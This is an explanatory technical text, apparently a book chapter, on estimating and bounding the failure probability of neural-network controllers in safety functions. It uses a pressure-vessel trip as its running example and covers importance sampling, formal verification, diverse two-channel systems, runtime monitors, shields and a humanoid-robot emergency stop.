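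Zhao and colleagues listed the assumption that demands are independent as another open problem. They reported a general belief that the assumption matters little when failures are rare or absent, and called for more conservative studies. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* develops a conservative method that does not assume independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that dropping the assumption can change the result completely, and that in the worst case more failure-free tests eventually reduce confidence.

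In the vessel example, passing more tests can lower confidence in the network. Suppose a bad network's test results are perfectly correlated, so that it passes either every test or none. With a PFD just above 0.0056, it has a 0.994 probability of passing them all, however many there are. A good network with a PFD of 0.001 and independent tests becomes less likely to pass them all as the number of tests grows. The team starts with 70 per cent confidence that the network is good, but this falls to 58 per cent after 534 passes and 10 per cent after 3,000. By then, a perfect record is more likely to come from a bad network whose flaw the tests cannot expose than from a good network.

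It is reasonable to suspect that the tests could miss a flaw, even if few engineers would take the extreme case literally. A network that fails only on slow cold starts would pass any number of runs in a simulator that never produces one. The team can gather evidence that the tests would catch such flaws by generating each overpressure from scratch instead of varying a few templates, and by checking that networks with known flaws fail about as often as they should.

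## Estimating rarer failures by simulation and formal analysis

In a working day, a simulator can run the 534 failure-free demands that the vessel's network needs. Stricter targets take far more runs. Without the relief valve, the whole trip would need a PFD of 0.0001, and the network could account for only part of that. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robotics policy that fails in about 0.00036 of its runs, or one in 2,800. Engineers would need about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures, and the estimate would still have a relative error of 10 per cent.

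Engineers can estimate lower failure probabilities by making failures artificially common in a simulator and correcting the count afterwards, or they can calculate an upper bound from a mathematical model of the plant and the network.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that whether the network fails depends only on the vessel's temperature when an overpressure begins. Let x be the number of standard deviations by which the vessel is colder than average at that moment, and suppose x follows a standard normal distribution. The network fails by leaving the feed open whenever x is above 4. Its PFD is then 0.000032, or about one failure in 32,000 overpressures.

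In plain simulation, engineers draw x from the normal distribution and count failures. With n runs and a failure probability p, the relative error is about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10 per cent therefore requires 100/p runs, or about 3.2 million here, of which only about 100 fail.

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer:

1. Choose a sampling distribution q that makes failures common. Here q is a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0, so half the runs fail.
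2. Draw each x from q and run the simulator.
3. Give each failure a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is now the true probability density of x. This *likelihood ratio* is small when q makes x much more common than it really is. Runs without a failure count as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

For these two normal distributions, the weight is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

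Suppose four runs have x at 3.7, 4.1, 4.5 and 5. The first does not fail, so it counts as zero. The others have weights of 0.000225, 0.000045 and 0.000006, and the average over all four runs is 0.000069. This is about twice the true value, which is fairly close for only four runs.

The estimate is correct on average because q cancels out. If f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

∫ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x) dx = ∫ p(x) × f(x) dx = PFD

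The number of runs depends on how much the weights vary. Here the average squared weight, counting successes as zero, is e¹⁶ × Φ(−8), or 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. That is 5.5 times the square of the PFD, so a relative error of 10 per cent takes

n = (5.5 − 1) / 0.1² ≈ 450 runs

This is about 7,000 times fewer than plain simulation.

### When the samples miss a failure region

The engineers in this example knew where the failures were. Suppose the network also fails when the vessel is more than three standard deviations *warmer* than average (x below −3), which raises the true PFD to 0.00138. With q centred on 4, only about one run in 800 billion falls below −3. The 450 runs therefore still give an estimate of about 0.000032 with an apparent error of 10 per cent, although the true PFD is 44 times higher.

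The estimate is still correct on average, but this is useless in practice because the average depends on runs below −3, which would each have a weight of at least 485 million and which nobody will ever see. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. It is hard to notice because the weights that do appear look well behaved.

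A common precaution is to draw some runs from the ordinary distribution. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of the runs from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If α is one half, estimating the failures above 4 takes about 1,000 runs instead of 450. About 500 of those come from the ordinary distribution, and they have roughly an even chance of including a failure below −3. The precaution therefore protects against a missed region only as well as a plain test of 500 demands would.

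Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper bound that allows for such misses. With a probability of at least 1 − β,

PFD ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of runs, Z is the average weighted result, V is its sample variance and W is the largest possible weight. Suppose the network fails only above 4, and the engineers want to show with 95 per cent confidence that its PFD is below 0.0001. With W at 2, the last term is about 17/N, so they need about 250,000 runs. A plain test needs only 30,000 if none of them fails, although this network would have just a 39 per cent chance of passing. So at these probabilities the guarantee costs everything that importance sampling gained.

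The bound does better when failures are more common. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a conventional controller. The failure probability was about 0.0137, estimated from 100 million plain runs. With a million runs, their bound was 0.0138, while plain counting gave 0.0143.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* requires a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the peak pressure in the vessel, but it doesn't require a guess about where the failures are. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses the method for a quite different problem, traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

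The engineers first simulate, say, 1,000 overpressures and keep those that peak above 15 bar. They copy these until they have 1,000 again, and change the disturbances in each copy slightly. They accept or reject each change so that the copies stay above 15 bar and remain as likely as such runs really are. Then they count how many peak above 16 bar, and continue until they reach the rupture pressure of 20 bar. The PFD is the product of the fractions that pass each level. With five levels, it might be

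0.20 × 0.15 × 0.12 × 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.000032

If these 5,000 runs were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 19 per cent. The real error is larger because many of the runs are altered copies of the same few earlier runs. Plain simulation would need about 850,000 runs to reach a 19 per cent error. In the adaptive version of the method, the program sets each level using the results so far.

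Peak pressure may be a poor score for the vessel's trip because it has no intermediate levels between success and failure. If the network shuts the feed, the pressure might peak at 14.5 bar, and if it doesn't, the vessel ruptures. The network's highest output during the overpressure might be a better score, since a value barely above the shutdown threshold indicates a near miss. Even this score gives no warning of a flaw that appears abruptly, and all the copies may descend from runs near one failure region while another goes unexplored.

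*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving systems, recommends subset simulation, which also breaks a rare failure into intermediate levels. The practitioners consulted for the review already used similar techniques. Their main difficulty was the large number of variables needed to describe a driving scenario.

### Training an adversary to find failures

Where nobody knows which disturbances cause failures, a second learned program can search for them. Importance sampling has been applied to self-driving cars since at least 2018, when O'Kelly and colleagues published a paper on it. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) note that learned versions had been tried only on simple, academic driving software. They tested two such methods on a commercial truck's planner,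 which uses rules and optimisation instead of a neural policy. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

In the first method, *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement learning agent chooses the noise at each moment. It earns more reward for likely noise and loses reward if the run ends without a collision. The second method trains a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, to produce whole sequences of noise. After each round, the method retrains the model on the 30 per cent of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together.

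| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The agent chose the noise to cause collisions, so the 94.6 per cent is not a collision probability. To estimate that probability, engineers would have to weight each collision by how likely its noise really is. On average, the agent's noise was about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than the diffusion model's, so these collisions would add practically nothing to the estimate. If the noise model is right, the plain runs support a collision probability below 0.0015 with 95 per cent confidence.

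The agent's collisions nearly all followed a similar pattern, which Warner and colleagues call *mode collapse*. They are still useful for finding and fixing faults, but an estimate based on them could miss other failure regions. The diffusion model found more varied and more likely failures. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

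#### Policies that act at random

A policy that chooses its actions partly at random can fail on rare occasions even when the situation is always the same. Yang and colleagues studied this in language models, which choose each word or word fragment at random from a learned distribution. They alter the weights of a copy of the model until it produces the rare event more often. They then sample from the copy and use the likelihood ratio to correct the count.

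The tests covered more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events that required a particular token to appear, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain simulation, even when training was counted. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95 per cent of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is a good result for such rare events, but a factor of 16 spans more than one SIL, and none of the tests involved a physical plant.

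Long runs make the weights unstable, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose random noise affects the vessel's sensors once a second for a minute, and the engineers shift every noise value by half a standard deviation. The average squared weight over all runs is then e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so a few runs may dominate the estimate. It would be better to shift the noise only at the moments that affect whether the run ends in failure, but the engineers would need to know which moments those are.

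### Upper bounds from formal analysis

Formal analysis covers every state in a region at once, while simulation checks a finite number of cases. Engineers divide the possible states of the plant into small cells, such as pressures from 13 to 13.5 bar that are rising by 0.1 to 0.2 bar per second. For each cell, a verification program calculates output ranges that contain every action the network could take there. The ranges may also include actions that the network never takes. Any error from this *overapproximation* therefore overstates the risk of failure.

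The cells then become the states of a Markov model with a choice of actions. The program sets the failure probability to 1 for cells that contain a failure and to 0 for all others, and repeatedly updates every remaining cell with

B(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ × max over c′ of B(c′)

Here B(c) is the failure probability for cell c, a is any action the network might take there, and pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as the valve sticking. Each outcome may lead to several cells c′, and the program uses the one with the highest B(c′). Once the values stop changing, each B(c) is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

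Suppose one cell of the vessel has two possible next cells, a low-pressure one with a bound of 0.0001 and a high-pressure one with a bound of 0.2. If the network shuts the feed, the pressure falls with a probability of 0.99. If the network leaves it open, the pressure falls with a probability of only 0.3. The two actions give

feed shut: 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0021

feed open: 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

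If the network leaves the feed open in even one small corner of the cell, the whole cell gets a bound of 0.14. Splitting the cell gives most of it a bound of 0.0021 and leaves 0.14 only for the corner. A useful bound therefore requires many small cells near the boundaries between actions and near the dangerous states.

#### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applied this to networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network had five hidden layers of 25 units and four continuous inputs: the relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and the time until the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. An encounter was a failure if the aircraft were also within 100 feet vertically at that time.

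On a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave an upper bound of 1, which holds for any probability. Splitting the critical cells further lowered the bound to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells and 0.0268 with 12 million. The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave an upper bound of 0.0605 for any encounter that begins 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally.

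If each encounter counts as a demand, that is a PFD of at most 0.0605 and an RRF of at least 16. The true PFD for average encounters should be lower, because the bound is for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast. In the model, the aircraft also accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time after an advisory, so the bound includes the effect of pilot error.

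#### Short horizons and few variables

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated similar bounds for balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart, two standard control problems. Their networks had three layers of 64 units. In one step out of five, a fault made the chosen action happen twice.

| Problem | Continuous variables | Time covered | Upper bound on failure probability | Computing time |
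|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (Katz and colleagues) | 4 | 40 seconds | 0.0605 | about 10 days |
| Pendulum (Bacci and Parker) | 2 | 7 steps | varies by starting state, zero for some | about 50 minutes |
| Pole on cart (Bacci and Parker) | 4 | 7 steps | varies by starting state, near zero for many | about 30 minutes |

The vessel's network has 30 chances to act in time, so a bound that covers only the first seven steps would give little information about whether the vessel ruptures.

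The number of sensors is a bigger obstacle, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Katz and colleagues avoid most of this growth by using large cells where the network always takes the same action, but they don't expect the method to work for images. On the vessel, the method would suit a small network that reads only pressure and its rate of rise.

*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds for systems with normally distributed noise, but only where the plant itself follows linear equations.

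#### Certificates

A *certificate* can bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state without a table of cells for the Markov model. It is a function V that gives every state a danger score. The score must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least β in every unsafe state, and it must not rise on average as the system runs. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/β, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with one pound and plays only fair games has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β pounds. The vessel's limit of 0.0056 would need a β of at least 179.

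*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes how to train such a function as a neural network together with the controller, so that the controller learns to behave in ways the certificate can cover. A program must still prove that the conditions hold in every state, because a score that rises between the tested points would invalidate the bound. The bound can be far above the true probability because it uses only the average change in the score.

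#### EigenSafe

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, criticise bounds of this kind as often too conservative and estimate the safety probability directly. For a fixed policy, they show that the probability of staying safe for t steps from a state x eventually approaches

c × φ(x) × γᵗ

where c is a constant, γ is the long-run chance of surviving one more step, and φ(x) shows how safe the starting state is compared with others. A neural network learns φ and γ from recorded or simulated transitions, without a model of the plant.

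The result is an estimate with no guaranteed upper bound. Jang and colleagues warn that it can overestimate safety while the policy is still learning, and that it depends on examples of failure. A plant has very few such examples, whereas in their robot experiment, in which an arm poured almonds into a pan, 203 of the 353 recorded attempts ended in a spill or a collision.

γ would also have to be estimated very precisely. If the vessel's pressure controller acts once a second, a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means that γ differs from 1 by only 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that value of γ to exactly 1. *EigenSafe* looks more useful for choosing the safer of two actions, as in its experiments, than for supporting a PFD.

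### Errors in the simulator

All these figures describe a model of the plant, its sensors and its disturbances, so the real PFD could be higher than an upper bound that is mathematically correct for the model. Katz and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for their model of how the aircraft move, and Bacci and Parker assume that the plant's behaviour is known.

The estimated probability of a rare failure is particularly sensitive to the assumed disturbances. In the importance sampling example, suppose the real standard deviation of the vessel's temperature is 10 per cent larger than in the simulator. The probability of a failure above 4 rises from 0.000032 to 0.00014, more than four times as high. If failures began at 2 instead, the probability would be only 1.5 times as high. The shape of the distribution matters even more. A Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and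 the simulator's standard deviation has more extreme values and gives a probability of 0.0018, 56 times the original estimate. A few hundred temperature records would probably not be enough to tell which distribution was right that far from the average.

Warner and colleagues simulate the largest noise that the truck's sensor specification allows, rather than measuring the real noise. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well as the simulated one. This seems sensible for the size of the noise, but it would not cover errors that last longer than the simulated ones, such as a sensor that reads wrong for several seconds in fog.

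The plant model can be wrong too. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that networks verified as safe in simulation have performed poorly in the real world. Their method measures how far each run stays from failure, then adds an allowance for the difference between the simulated and real systems. They illustrate it with a small racing car and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline.

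On the vessel, the engineers could repeat a set of real overpressures in the simulator and compare the peak pressures. If a real peak exceeds the rupture pressure of 20 bar, either the simulated peak is above 19.5, or the simulator is too low by at least 0.5 bar. So

real PFD ≤ P(simulated peak above 19.5) + P(simulator too low by 0.5 bar or more)

Suppose the first probability is 0.0005, and no real test differs from the simulation by as much as 0.5 bar. The number of real tests then limits the second probability in the same way as a count of failure-free demands:

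| Real tests compared | Limit on simulator error, 95% confidence | Limit on real PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0035 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

The engineers would need about 590 real tests to stay within the vessel's limit of 0.0056, which is more than the 534 they would need to test the trip directly, without the simulator. Making the simulated failures rarer wouldn't help, because the simulator error accounts for most of the total.

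They can lower the limit on the PFD only by assuming more about that error. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12 bar, the probability of an error above 0.5 bar is about 0.000015, and the limit drops to about 0.0005. But 300 tests are too few to confirm that large errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies.

Physical limits are a safer basis for the allowance. Cleaveland and colleagues show how to calculate it for systems in which small differences can have only limited effects. If the vessel's pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar per second and the real valve closes at most five seconds later than the simulated one, the delay can add no more than 0.5 bar. The engineers can time the valve without needing hundreds of overpressures, but they still have to check that the simulator doesn't underestimate the pressure for some other reason.

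## Combining a learned controller with a conventional safety function

A company can avoid most of this testing by keeping the network out of the trip. In the usual arrangement, the network controls the pressure, and a conventional trip with its own transmitter, logic and valve provides all the risk reduction that the company claims. The company then needs a PFD only for the trip, which it can calculate with the hardware formulas. But the network still determines how often the trip must act and in what circumstances.

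### How the policy changes the demands

The vessel's old controller caused 0.1 overpressures a year. Suppose the network holds the pressure closer to 10 bar on ordinary days but reacts badly to unusual gas flows, and causes 0.5 overpressures a year. With the relief valve's PFD of 0.01 and a tolerable rupture frequency of 0.00001 a year, the layer of protection analysis now gives

required RRF = 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.00001 = 500

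The old controller required an RRF of only 100. The trip is unchanged and its RRF is still 228, but that is no longer enough. With the new controller, the vessel would rupture 0.000022 times a year, more than twice the tolerable rate.

The company could add a second trip channel, which would raise the RRF to about 4,100, or it could improve the policy. The existing trip is sufficient if there are no more than 0.228 overpressures a year. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the policy stays below that rate requires 13 vessel-years without an overpressure, which would take 100 similar vessels seven weeks. A policy as good as the old controller would have only a 27 per cent chance of passing such a short trial. Even a longer trial is far easier than testing a network used in the trip, because the existing trip protects the vessels throughout.

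The new overpressures may also rise faster than the old ones. The trip's shutdown valve takes 15 seconds to close. If the network opened the feed valve wide and the pressure rose by 0.5 bar per second, the pressure would go from 14 to 20 bar in 12 seconds, and even a trip with no faults would close the shutdown valve too late. If one overpressure in 100 rose that fast, the trip's PFD would increase from 0.0044 to 0.0144 and its RRF would fall to 69. A mechanical stop that limits how far the feed valve can open would prevent this, whatever the network does.

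Training can make both problems worse. If the simulator includes the trip and training penalises only ruptures, the network can run close to 14 bar without penalty because the trip corrects its mistakes. Engineers should therefore penalise every demand on the trip during training and count demands when they compare policies.

### Why the two PFDs cannot be multiplied

The company might instead want to claim credit for a network as a second trip channel beside the conventional one, so that either can shut off the feed. Suppose each channel has a PFD of about 0.01. If they failed independently, both would fail on about one overpressure in 10,000.

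Now suppose 1 per cent of overpressures are hard, perhaps because they occur in a frost that distorts several readings at once. Each channel fails on 90 per cent of the hard overpressures and on 0.1 per cent of the rest:

PFD of each channel = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999

both fail = 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.0081

The pair has an RRF of 123, not the 10,000 it would have if the channels failed independently. When one channel fails, the overpressure is probably a hard one, so the other channel also fails with a probability of 0.81. In the beta-factor model, this is a β of 81 per cent, far above the values typical of hardware.

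The general argument comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report. They imagined a population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the fraction of these programs that fail on it. Picking two programs at random makes the choices independent, but both programs then have to handle the same input, so the probability that both fail is the average of θ²:

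P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, this is 0.0001 + 0.0080. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard, so programs written by separate teams do not, in general, fail independently. The same reasoning applies to networks if the population is all the networks that one training process could produce from different random starting weights.

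Adding more channels may not help either. Eckhardt and Lee studied systems that take the majority result of several programs, and asked whether there might be a best number of programs. There is one in the example, where three voting channels have a PFD of 0.0097, slightly better than one channel. With nine channels the PFD is marginally worse than with one, because each channel is usually wrong on the hard overpressures and voting makes the wrong answer almost certain.

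Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to channels developed by different methods, such as a trained network and a hand-written rule. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = PFD_A × PFD_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair has a lower PFD than independent channels would. The table shows the size of this effect when each channel has its own hard 1 per cent of overpressures. Each channel has a PFD of 0.00999 in every row.

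| Share of hard overpressures common to both channels | Both fail | RRF of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0081 | 123 |
| Half | 0.0041 | 250 |
| A tenth | 0.00083 | 1,200 |
| 1% (same as independence) | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| None | 0.000019 | 53,000 |

Testing each channel alone cannot show which of these rows applies. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the necessary parameters are difficult to estimate, and treats the model as essentially conceptual. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues list dividing a two-channel target between a neural network and its partner as an open problem.

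The two channels on the vessel may fail on few of the same demands, since a rule that compares the pressure with 14 bar can easily handle the slow cold start that the network fails on. But the channels may have more failures in common than their designs suggest. If the network was trained on overpressures recorded by the old trip, the training data would omit any that the trip failed to detect. The same engineers may also have overlooked the same hazard when they chose the setpoint and when they built the simulator.

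Engineers can test how often both channels miss the same overpressure by running the conventional logic on the cases the network missed. Suppose the network misses 40 of 10,000 simulated overpressures, and the conventional logic shuts the feed in all 40. With 95 per cent confidence, the conventional logic misses at most 7 per cent of the overpressures the network misses, so the probability that both miss a given overpressure is at most about 0.0003. This only works if the simulator includes the faults that would affect both channels, such as plugged transmitter lines.

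### A channel simple enough to have no faults

A different argument gives a product without assuming that the channels fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed it in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, starting from the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor's primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, far too many to claim that it was free of faults. Its secondary system was simple enough that such a claim was at least conceivable.

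Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument uses A's PFD, written p_A, and the probability that B has *any* fault that could make it fail, written p_B:

1. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B has a fault.
2. Assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does.
3. B either has a fault or does not, before any demand arrives. Knowing which gives no information about whether A fails on this particular demand.
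4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

Hard demands do not invalidate the product, because step 2 already assumes that a faulty B fails on every demand on which A fails. However, p_B is usually much larger than B's PFD, because a program with one obscure fault counts as faulty even if it fails on only one demand in a million.

The bound requires "no fault" to mean that B never violates the safety requirement itself, such as shutting the feed above 14 bar, and not merely that it follows its written specification. The channels must also share as little equipment as possible, and the tests that establish p_A must be statistically valid. If B fails even once in its final tests, the claim no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel.

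The last condition concerns the assessors. They don't know p_A or p_B exactly, and a surprise in one channel may change their opinion of the other. If A fails a test because someone misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels, which gives

PFD ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

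They consider 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B plausible for a well-designed system. The total PFD is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives an RRF of roughly 50,000. Half of this PFD comes from C, so making either channel ten times better would reduce the total by less than half. The value for p_B is the least certain. They concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities, and they chose 10⁻² to be cautious.

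On the vessel, the network can be channel A, because the argument requires only a PFD for that channel, and tests can provide one. It could not be channel B, because no one can credibly claim that a network with a dozen inputs has no faults. Suppose the network misses a fraction 0.004 of overpressures, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the 14-bar comparison, or something else in B's design, is wrong. With C at 10⁻⁵, design faults contribute at most 0.004 × 0.01 + 10⁻⁵ = 0.00005 to the pair's PFD.

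Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures but note that they are easy to add. If each channel has the hardware of the existing trip and 5 per cent of hardware failures are shared, the total PFD is about 0.00035, an RRF of 2,800. Two conventional channels have a higher RRF of 4,100, but that figure counts only hardware failures and leaves out any program fault the two channels share. The network is worth adding only if such a fault is a serious concern, or if the network can detect overpressures that a single pressure reading would miss.

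Assessors who prefer confidence limits can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a rule that Littlewood and Rushby quote from later work by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo. If a team is 95 per cent confident that the network's PFD is below 0.0056 and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 0.01, it can be at least 85 per cent confident that the pair's PFD is below 0.000056. The rule holds whether or not the team's two beliefs are independent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", where dependence between the assessor's beliefs is still a difficulty.

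### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the network's behavior and overrides it before the trip has to act. On the vessel, a simple program could predict the pressure 30 seconds ahead and close the feed control valve if the prediction exceeds 13 bar. If the monitor works, it prevents the overpressure from placing a demand on the trip.

To give the monitor a PFD, engineers have to estimate how often it misses a developing hazard, how often it reacts too late, and how often the fallback action fails. Suppose it misses 2 per cent of the network's dangerous episodes and reacts too late in 1 per cent of those it detects, and the fallback fails in 0.44 per cent of the remaining cases:

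PFD = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.0044 = 0.034

This is an RRF of about 29, and even a perfect fallback would raise it only to 34. The estimates must come from episodes that this network produces, because a monitor tested on an older controller's errors may be slower to recognise a new controller's errors.

A less effective monitor would be enough for the vessel. With the existing trip, the policy with 0.5 overpressures a year would be acceptable if the monitor stopped a little over half of them. IEC 61511 would also limit the RRF of a monitor in the ordinary control system to 10. If the monitor used the trip's shutdown valve as its fallback, a stuck valve would disable both layers.

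The remaining overpressures may also be harder than average for the trip. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), the central question about programs that keep a controller within safe limits is how likely they are to fail at the same time as the controller. For a monitor simple enough that it may have no faults, Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound like the one for two channels. The rate of controller failures that the monitor doesn't stop is at most the controller's failure rate times the probability that the monitor has a fault, plus a term for shared parts such as sensors.

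A fault-free monitor can still check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor, working as its designers had specified, treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset the system that carried the data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

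Two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel in February 2005, although other tanks still held plenty. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer did not pass on its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers did this to avoid false alarms. They argue that monitoring how the fuel was distributed between the tanks would have given a much earlier warning.

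False alarms need a separate estimate because a monitor makes so many decisions. A monitor that checks the vessel every second makes about 32 million checks a year. If it wrongly intervened once per million checks, it would close the feed about 32 times a year, and the operators would soon look for a way to disable it.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) reports a test of this trade-off for Hitachi. A simulated robot arm, trained by trial and error, had to move a workpiece without hitting a worker who entered its space in various ways. The researchers added three kinds of protective measure around its neural network and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure made the robot safer, and combining all three worked better than using any one. The measures also stopped the robot in some scenarios that it would have completed safely without them. Fraunhofer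 IKS considers the lost production acceptable but publishes no rates for collisions or interventions, so the result cannot be converted into an RRF. Even 10,000 scenarios without a collision would show only that the failure probability is below about 0.0003, with 95 per cent confidence.

#### Shields with a proof

A *shield* is a monitor that checks every action against a model of the plant and replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) approves an action only if a fallback controller can keep the system safe starting from any state that could follow. Otherwise the fallback acts. If the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, it can never leave the safe region. The shield also looks several steps ahead to choose a replacement that still serves the task.

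The proof covers only the next states that the model lists. If the vessel's model didn't include the feed control valve sticking, the shield could approve an action that leads to a rupture. Jin and colleagues assume that the engineers already have a sufficiently cautious model and a safe fallback controller. They tested the method in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds of a few squares. To derive a PFD, engineers would have to estimate the probability that the model is wrong and add the probabilities that the sensors, the processor and the fallback fail.

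The method in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does not require a known model. It trains one policy for the task and a backup policy for safety. A shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the task policy takes its next action and the backup policy then takes over. It allows the action only if this probability is below a limit for that step, and the limits for all steps together must not exceed the total allowed risk.

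The limits become very small over long periods of operation. If the vessel's pressure controller acts once a second and is allowed a 0.1 probability of causing an overpressure in a year, the average limit per step is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A shield that learned its probabilities from data would need an enormous number of examples to tell 3 × 10⁻⁹ from 3 × 10⁻⁸. The guarantee also depends on checking each limit correctly and on starting in a state that the backup policy can keep safe. The backup policy is also a trained network, so it needs the same evidence as any other. A conventional fallback is much easier to justify where shutting a valve is enough.

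### When cutting the power is dangerous

Every arrangement described so far relies on an action that makes the plant safe without help from the network. A walking robot has no such action, because it falls over when it loses power. The feasibility study by Ding and colleagues, published in August 2026, examines how this affects the calculation.

The researchers built a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot picks up small cubes and puts them down. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. If someone interrupts the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless message and the robot must come to a balanced standstill. If the connection fails and messages stop arriving, a *watchdog* timer expires and triggers the same response.

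Ding and colleagues use the Siemens emergency-stop example, in which two contactors cut the power, for comparison. The table gives the example's PFH values in units of 10⁻⁹ per hour and lists the equipment that does each job in the robot cell.

| Stage | ISO 13849 | IEC 62061 | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.1 | Light curtain and emergency stop |
| Evaluation | 5.0 | 5.0 | Safety controller |
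| Reaction | 1.5 | 7.3 | Wireless message and balancing policy |
| Total | 7.4 | 12.4 | No figure |

Both totals are well below the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for PL e. Engineers can calculate the PFH of the robot cell's detection and evaluation stages in the same way, although Ding and colleagues have not yet done so for the parts they installed. The reaction stage has no PFH because nobody has established how often the robot's balancing policy fails. The onboard computer that receives the message is not safety-rated either.

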